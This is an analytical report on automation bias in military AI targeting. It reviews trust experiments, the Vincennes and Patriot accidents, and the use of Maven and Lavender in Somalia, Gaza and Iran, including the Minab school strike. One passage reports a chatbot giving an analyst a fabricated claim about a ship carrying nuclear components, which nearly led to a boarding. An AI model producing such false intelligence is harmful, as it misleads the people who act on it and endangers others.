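*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people knew more about it. People who knew nothing about AI would distrust it, people who knew a little would trust it too much, and people who knew a lot would trust it about as much as it deserves. The results fitted this curve, though the least informed distrusted AI only slightly.

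The West Point results cast doubt on Horowitz and Kahn's argument that the public could stand in for the military because there was no reason to expect soldiers to identify aircraft differently. The cadets knew more about AI, which fits the curve, but in the 2026 analysis knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice after the researchers controlled for whether someone was a cadet. Something else about the cadets, such as military training or the kind of person who applies to West Point, may explain the gap.

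### When people ignore the machine

The largest military experiment found more distrust of AI than trust. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross rebuilt the interface of a real targeting system and used it to test 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study.

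The comparison measures which source people prefer, which is not quite the same as automation bias. Suppose reviewers approve 70 of 100 bad targets when an officer proposes them and 60 when software does. They are warier of the software but still approve most of its bad targets. To test whether people defer too much, researchers would have to include targets they knew were bad and give participants evidence against them.

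Wariness about each target may not limit the total number approved either. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. Reviewers who rejected half of the system's targets would still approve more than 9,000 a year. Shereshevsky worries that this would remove a restraint armies once had because they could not find more to attack.

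*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes an Australian experiment with 81 trainee officers. Each trainee watched 12 short clips as if through the camera of a remote-controlled gun. In each clip a stranger approached friendly troops, and the trainee decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those an AI system would add, which were sometimes wrong. Whether right or wrong, the labels made no statistically significant difference to whether trainees fired.

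But the trainees needed help. In the clearer version of one set of clips, according to the fitted model, they made the right decision about 93 percent of the time when the stranger held a rifle, but only about 29 percent of the time when the stranger held a camera. An accurate label on the camera might have prevented some of the mistaken shots if the trainees had trusted it. The researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong, which may be why they ignored the labels altogether.

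Senior American officers also say their trust depends on how well a system performs. Lushenko (2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*) surveyed students at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI in an imaginary war, varying nine features of the system and its results. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers also trusted AI more when people kept some control over it and when international rules governed it. But a survey of trust can't show how the same officers would handle a queue of targets.

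Researchers often expect high stakes to make people distrust machines, and the Israeli result supports this. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), a civilian experiment, people deferred more to wrong AI advice when more depended on the answer, but the difference was not statistically significant. So far, people seem to ignore the machine when they can look for themselves or when someone has just warned them about it, and to rely on it when its answer is hard to check or when it has nearly always been right.

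### What happens under time pressure

JADC2 is supposed to shorten decisions, so time is the variable that matters most, but the military experiments barely test it. The West Point team used time limits of ten and seven seconds but reports no separate result for the shorter one. Lushenko's nine features did not include time. Horowitz and Kahn deliberately left time out because they thought earlier research had settled the matter.

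Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note in *Stuck on Suggestions* that people short of time relied more on automation in some experiments and less in others. Their own experiment is the most useful one available, although it concerns medicine. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI program's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The program was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

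In about 7 percent of the estimates made with AI, an expert who had been right when working alone adopted a wrong answer from the program. This happened no more often under time pressure, but the errors were larger because the experts moved further toward the program's figure. AI still improved accuracy overall and made up for much of the accuracy that experts working alone lost when they hurried. On this evidence, a rushed person does better with AI than without it, but makes larger errors when the program is badly wrong.

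Researchers describe this pull with a weight, *w*, between 0 and 1. The final estimate is (1 − *w*) times the person's own estimate plus *w* times the machine's. Suppose an officer thinks 20 civilians are in a building and the software estimates 4. With a weight of 0.4, the officer settles on about 14, but if hurrying raises the weight to 0.6, the officer settles on about 10. The strike might then look proportionate when it is not, even though the officer has not simply accepted the software's figure. Approving a target is a yes-or-no choice, so the finding applies more directly to such estimates than to approvals.

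### The Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's data tapes, summarized in the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, recorded the airliner climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification signal. Sailors in the ship's combat information center instead reported a signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, then told the captain that the aircraft was descending toward them. Captain Will Rogers fired two missiles when it was roughly ten miles away, killing all 290 people on board.

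Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry, whose findings the defense secretary approved that August, found that the airliner had been climbing inside its normal air corridor (U.S. Department of Defense, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, 1988). In the first public account, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said it was outside the corridor and diving (Los Angeles Times, *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*).

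The ship's Aegis system had recorded the flight correctly. The fighter signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left the equipment pointed at the airfield after the airliner flew on. Investigators thought that once the crew expected an F-14, they unconsciously read the data to fit. The displays made misreading easier because altitude did not appear on the large screens. Sailors had to read it from small ones and work out for themselves whether it was rising. Crowe asked for better displays.

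Rogers decided to fire about 3 minutes 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat, and he was directing a gun battle for much of that time. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that Crowe said Rogers never received the clear evidence needed to rule out an attack, and that the inquiry faulted an officer for not checking the information sent to Rogers. Rogers could not have waited much longer, because an aircraft at that speed covers about seven miles a minute.

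*What is Human in Judgment?* treats the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its answer. The inquiry supports the weaker claim that Aegis had the right altitude and signal but the crew apparently misread them, rather than rejecting an explicit identification. Under JADC2, a program might well display that identification, which could have saved Flight 655 if the crew had believed it.

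### The Patriots

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe simultaneous human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and grew worse because units normally relied on the automatic settings.

In the first case, on March 23, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its speed and descent matched very broad criteria for such missiles. The battery also received no valid identification signal from the aircraft, whose equipment may have failed. The crew believed a missile was heading for them and had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still in transit, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a nearby battery,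 and they lacked the wider picture of aircraft in the area. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry reported in 2004 that the Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at recognizing false alarms. It also found that if the crew had held fire a little longer, the software would probably have corrected itself as the Tornado's path changed. This is the clearest evidence in either accident that a slower decision would have been better. But the crew could not have known that, and waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

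The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot died on April 2. According to later accounts, the Patriot's radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. The battery fired because it was set to do so automatically.

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
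| Machine | Correct data, poor displays | Classified an aircraft as a missile | Showed a missile that did not exist |
| People | Misread the altitude and matched a stray signal to the airliner | Accepted the software's answer | Readied launchers that were set to fire automatically |
| Time | 3 minutes 40 seconds, during a gun battle | About a minute | Unclear, but probably short |
| Training | Little experience of real combat | Trained to act fast and trust the system | Similar training |

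The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's record in 2005. It found that allied aircraft had flown about 41,000 missions, while Patriots had engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile, it would make about two such mistakes, nearly a quarter of the number of real missiles. The board wanted operators to have more control of the battery, but that would help only if they could recognize a false alarm, which their training had not prepared them to do.

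The Patriot crews trusted incorrect information from their system, while the crew of the Vincennes overlooked correct information from theirs. All of them were expecting an attack, and the first two crews had very little time. Nobody knows how many crews under the same pressure decided correctly, because inquiries study the failures. The accidents therefore can't show how much more often people make mistakes when they hurry.

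### Remedies that researchers have tested

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines accidents with air defenses, airliners and Tesla's driver assistance, and recommends better training, design and procedures. The evidence for training is the gap between the cadets and the public, 8 percent against 18, but people weren't randomly assigned to attend West Point, so something other than training may explain it. Rosbach and colleagues found that experienced pathologists relied on the AI less than beginners did. The Australian result suggests that a warning alone can make people ignore a system that might have helped them. Good training would probably have to show people where a system works and where it fails.

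The strongest result on interface design comes from Israel. When participants saw more detail about the information behind a recommendation, the gap in approval between strikes recommended by software and those recommended by human officers disappeared. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* adds that people evaluated recommendations more thoughtfully. But the smaller gap means they became relatively more willing to approve the software's strikes, which is an improvement only if those strikes were sound. The West Point paper cites research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely.

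Talbert, the Army Reserve officer who described the triage trap, would hide the software's confidence score until the analyst has made a first judgment. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested a related idea by showing people AI advice either before or after they made their own first decision. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first answered faster than those who decided first, and about as accurately. The two groups could still have made different errors, if those who decided first accepted wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often.

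No experiment seems to have tested the effect of adding a second human reviewer for targets. The closest study, *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), tested how far people conform when several AI advisers agree. In principle, a second reviewer could greatly reduce errors. If one reviewer accepts 8 percent of wrong recommendations and a second with the same error rate judges independently, fewer than 1 percent get past both. But a second reviewer who looks at the same screen and knows that the first has approved will not judge independently.

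The crew of a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, served as something like a second reviewer for the Vincennes. They tracked the same aircraft and judged it non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired. They were not fighting gunboats and had not made the same mistake about the signal. But they had no reason to think their opinion mattered, and the Vincennes crew did not ask for it. A second reviewer helps only if the first has to wait for an answer, and there may not be time to wait.

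### An experiment that would settle it

The best test would have officers who approve targets for a living work on a replica of their software. The researchers would randomly assign each officer a time limit for each target, such as ten seconds, one minute or five minutes. Some officers would work without recommendations, to show how well people judge unaided. The software should be wrong about as often as the real system is, and the officers should not know when it is wrong.

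Researchers would also have to count both how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) separates these errors and warns against measuring only how often people agree with the AI, because an officer who approves everything would score perfectly. In a few cases, the AI's recommendations should also leave out a better target that the sensors had found, because nobody in these experiments has had to notice a missing option.

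Suppose the software is wrong in 5 percent of cases, and the researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 8 to 16 percent in the share of wrong recommendations that officers accept. At each time limit, they would need about 255 wrong recommendations, and so about 5,100 recommendations in total. Reviewing 5,100 recommendations would take 14 hours at ten seconds each, 85 at one minute and 425 at five minutes. All three sets together would be a day's work for about 66 officers, or perhaps twice as many, because one officer's decisions tend to be similar.

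The Air Force already brings crews, new software and observers together for its DASH trials. In the next trial, it could plant errors in the software's recommendations and randomly vary the time limits.

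## AI-assisted targeting in war: Somalia, Gaza and Iran

In a war, unlike in an experiment, nobody knows beforehand which targets are false, and militaries keep most records secret. Journalists and casualty monitors have still learned a good deal about three cases: the American use of Project Maven in Somalia from 2017, Israel's use of the Lavender program in Gaza from 2023, and the American use of the Maven Smart System against Iran in 2026. According to published accounts, people made the final decisions in all three.

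### Somalia

The US military brought Maven's image-recognition software to Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia, in December 2017. The software searched drone video for people and vehicles, and American special forces at the base decided how to respond. Developers had first trained it on thousands of hours of footage from Somalia, so it should have worked better there than in places it had not been trained on. Colin Carroll, who led the work of integrating Maven, told Katrina Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan.

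Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), an analysis for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, compares the two years before the Maven software arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts.

| | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
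| Civilians killed per strike, at least | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of dead or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before Maven, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike for the other 19. The evidence for a higher toll per strike is weak. By the shares in the table, about nine strikes harmed civilians before Maven and 31 did after. Even if the risk per strike had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time.

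Strikes did increase, and finding more targets was one of Maven's purposes, but any of several other changes could have increased strikes and civilian deaths without AI. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of "active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes. American forces had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, they could now kill anyone they judged to be a member of the armed group al-Shabaab, whereas for most of the Obama years the person also had to threaten the United States. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

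The timing offers a way to separate the effect of the looser rules from that of Maven. The rules changed in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, so Airwars' "before" period includes nine months under the looser rules. If strikes had already jumped by the autumn of 2017, Maven could not have caused that jump. The "after" period includes an early stretch when analysts had stopped using Maven's algorithms. Airwars could divide its figures at March 2017, and again when analysts began to rely on the software, if the military ever discloses that date.

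The Intercept published the analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The headline is accurate that civilian deaths rose after the military implemented AI. Shabibi is right that there is no evidence the software reduced harm, but there is no good evidence that it increased harm either. The article says it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but no published figures support that claim either.

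Estimates of civilian deaths in Somalia have changed considerably. In The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020), Airwars put the number since 2007 at 71 to 139, while the US military admitted to two. Airwars' new minimum for just two of those years is 79, presumably because it has since learned of more cases. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command had announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by December 1, but that it stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

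### One strike where Maven's part is known

Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria in which Maven's role is much clearer. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. While most of the aircraft and sensors were watching the compound, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm laborers going home from an olive press. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

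Maven correctly found a vehicle. A person then had to judge whether the men in it were a threat, during a raid and so presumably within minutes. If Barakat's account is true, that judgment was wrong. Without Maven the men would probably have driven past unnoticed, so the software was part of the cause even though its output was correct. Better detection means commanders have to judge more people quickly, and a few of those judgments will be mistakes.

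### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender identified people instead of vehicles. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described it in an April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said it used surveillance data to score almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war.

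The officers said the army approved wide use of the list after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 percent were right. From then on, officers did not have to examine why the software had marked someone. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, because the armed groups had no women fighters. A second program alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home, where the air force often bombed him. The officers said that in those weeks commanders accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths when targeting a junior militant.

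Checking a target's sex catches few mistakes. If a list has 1,000 names, 100 of them wrong, and 20 of the wrong ones are women, the check removes those 20 and leaves 80 wrong names out of 980. Accuracy rises from 90 percent to about 92 percent. Spending two minutes on the same check would give the same result, because a target's sex is easy to determine and nobody is examining the evidence that the man belongs to Hamas.

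The Israeli military denied the central claims in a statement to The Guardian. It said it uses no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own directives.

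In both accounts, software combines intelligence about individuals and people approve the strikes. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), an essay by a former US Navy intelligence officer, accordingly classes Lavender as a decision-support system. The dispute is over whether analysts made the independent checks. Six officers gave specific testimony, but anonymously. The military's statement describes what its rules require and gives no review times or rejection rates. The statement could be accurate about the rules and the officers about the practice. The Israeli experiment in which military personnel were warier of software than of human intelligence officers does not settle this either, since wariness makes little difference when an officer has 20 seconds and permission to skip the evidence.

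Even on the officers' account, misidentification by the software would explain only part of the deaths. If the air force bombed 100 homes, ten of them because of a wrong name, and each bomb killed four bystanders, the strikes would kill 410 civilians, including the ten wrongly marked men. Without the wrong names, those ten men and the 40 bystanders near them would have lived. The other 360 would still have died, because commanders had decided to accept such deaths. Lavender's larger effect was probably to supply more names to strike, which is the effect of AI that Shereshevsky worries about. No public record links particular deaths to Lavender, so nobody outside the Israeli military can say how many resulted from its use.

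### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds across the whole force. This average does not measure how long anyone had to think about a target, since if 50 teams had worked at once, each would have handled one every 72 minutes.

The average also leaves out most of the work, which was done before the first missile was fired. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) draws on former military officials to describe the usual process for fixed targets. Analysts have built Central Command's target list over decades, and military lawyers scrutinize it. Reviewers check each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The Pentagon has not published how many reviewers took part.

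There are also signs that the review was less thorough than this process suggests. Planners added hundreds of locations to the potential target lists in the weeks before the war, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which cites The Washington Post. Sources told Bloomberg that Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes and that the pace of the first day left less time for extra confirmation, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). The 86-second average covers both headquarters that had been on the list for ten years and mobile launchers that appeared during the day, which would have had a far shorter review.

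Accounts also differ on what AI contributed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and to help choose weapons. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Taken literally, that would mean the force struck about as many targets as the software proposed and people rejected almost none, but the figures for targets suggested and struck are both round and may well be versions of the same one. Albergotti's sources say that AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets, and that the fixed ones came from existing lists.

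### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Torpey, following a Bloomberg investigation, writes that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck it.

The death toll is still uncertain. Iranian state media counted 182 dead, 168 of them children, according to KEYT. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175 in March. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran gave a lower figure in September, which YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports as at least 156 and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports as 157. Torpey gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. In all of the counts, most of the dead were children.

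There is much less doubt about who fired. By March 11, US officials were telling reporters that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. In an Associated Press reconstruction published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an official said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit. But publicly, President Trump said in March that Iran had done it, and later that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. Defense Secretary Hegseth alleged that Iran was using schools to launch attacks, but the officials who have described the inquiry blame old records, not any military use of this school.

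Central Command received the inquiry's findings in April. An official told KEYT that the delay since then was because the failures went back years and required a further look. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that the Pentagon was also slow to begin a related intelligence review. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them in late October.

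### How a school stayed on the target list

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Satellite images analyzed by Amnesty International show that a wall separating the school from the base was built sometime between 2013 and 2016, Air Force Times reported. A 2018 image shows painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, but American databases still listed the site as military.

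In 2019, one analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, so the people who built the strike package never saw the remarks. The site seems to have received little scrutiny. The Defense Intelligence Agency had historically given Iran's navy a lower priority than its missiles, according to the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.

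Planners put the site into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on the software. Some expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is unclear why.

| Step | What went wrong | Would more time have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Target database | It still listed the school as part of a naval base | Not without newer evidence |
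| Analyst's note, 2019 | The system that held it had no link to the database | Only if reviewers had searched that system |
| Maven | It recommended the site without questioning the record | No |
| Maven's users | Some assumed the software would catch old records | Probably, if they had looked for themselves |
| Staff who work to prevent civilian harm | Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site before the launch | Yes, but they also needed more people |

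### Whether AI was to blame

Officials told the Oman Observer's source in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because comparing old and new images or searching the internet would have revealed the school. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

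The September account reflects worse on the software's users than on the software. People created the false record and failed to correct it. Maven then treated the record as true and gave the site a high priority, and some staff thought the program had checked information that it had only sorted. In the usual experiments on automation bias, a person sees evidence against the machine's answer and discounts it, but the reviewers at Minab may never have seen such evidence, because they believed someone or something had already looked for it.

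Albergotti's argument that AI could have prevented the strike is also partly right. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and it has reportedly caught some. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its procedures and now uses AI more widely to verify intelligence. Such a check was probably possible before the war if anyone had asked for it. Staff may now wrongly trust the feature to find every error, when it can find only the kinds its designers thought of.

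Speed made things worse in at least two ways. A reviewer with ten spare minutes and an instruction to look outside the database would very likely have found the school's website. The wish for an overwhelming first day also meant the missiles arrived without warning on a school morning. In a slower campaign, the same false record might have led to the same strike a week later, but by then families would probably have been keeping their children at home. But more time would not have helped a reviewer who only reread the database entry, because the entry was internally consistent.

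AI can also be the source of false information. Torpey describes a separate case in which a chatbot gave a special operations analyst the fabricated claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. American forces nearly boarded the ship.

### The Pentagon and its critics

The Pentagon says the strike is still under investigation. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that "the United States does not target civilians". That may be true of what the planners intended, but the UN mission objected to how they checked the target. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. In its view, the Americans had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and the failure "went beyond mere negligence". "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than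 a criminal court would apply. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the mission reached the same conclusion about a strike on a sports facility, which killed 22 people according to YAC News. The missile in that strike scattered tungsten pellets over the facility and nearby homes, and the published accounts do not tie the strike to AI.

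Human Rights Watch had called in March for the United States to investigate Minab as a war crime. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Brian Hudson, Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026) complains more generally that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave harm to civilians. Such a rule would have been useful here, because even a day's pause might have been enough to find any other schools or clinics that old records had put on the target list. But a complete halt while Iran was firing missiles at American bases would also have led to deaths, so a pause limited to fixed targets near towns seems more practical.

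More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on March 12 whether Maven had identified the school as a target, and the Pentagon has not answered publicly. Witnesses were still raising the wider problem at the September hearing, which Oliverio covered. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believes a human made the final decision. He is very probably right, but that doesn't establish what the person knew.

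The Pentagon has not disclosed who approved the Minab target, how long that person spent on it, or whether they saw an image more recent than 2016. It is unclear whether planners would have struck the site on the first day without Maven's recommendation. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for a computer comparison of old and new images, which reviewers normally request when they notice something odd. Nor is it publicly known how many other entries on the target list were equally out of date. If 1 percent of the first day's 1,000 targets had such outdated entries, there would have been ten such strikes.

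### Records that would show whether review was real

Schiff's bill would require records, which would be most useful if they showed when the officer opened each target, which images and reports the officer looked at, how old they were, and when the officer approved or refused the target. Maven's computers could record all of this and may already do so. For Minab, the date of the newest image on the approver's screen would probably reveal more than how long the review took. For Lavender, review times for a random sample of the 37,000 names would show whether the 20-second reviews were typical.

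The log would also need to include the targets that the software proposed and people rejected, which a count of strikes leaves out. If 2 percent of proposed targets are bad and a careful reviewer catches half of them, that reviewer rejects one target in 100 and would approve 500 in a row less than 1 percent of the time. A log with 500 straight approvals would therefore be strong evidence that nobody was really reviewing the targets, unless far fewer than 2 percent of them were bad.

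To learn whether AI raises or lowers civilian harm, researchers would also need to know which strikes it contributed to, and how. Somalia alone had too few strikes for this. To detect a rise from 14 to 20 percent in the share of strikes that harm civilians, researchers would need about 600 strikes with AI and 600 without, and Airwars counted only 217 in total. In Iran, Hudson says Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 strikes, which leaves few without it for comparison. The best remaining method may be to compare strikes in which the software proposed the target with those in which it only helped to choose the weapon.

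In a report that Congress requires, the Pentagon accepted that two American attacks in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). With a small addition, such reports could also state, for each strike, whether software proposed the target, how long the approver spent on it and how old the newest evidence was.
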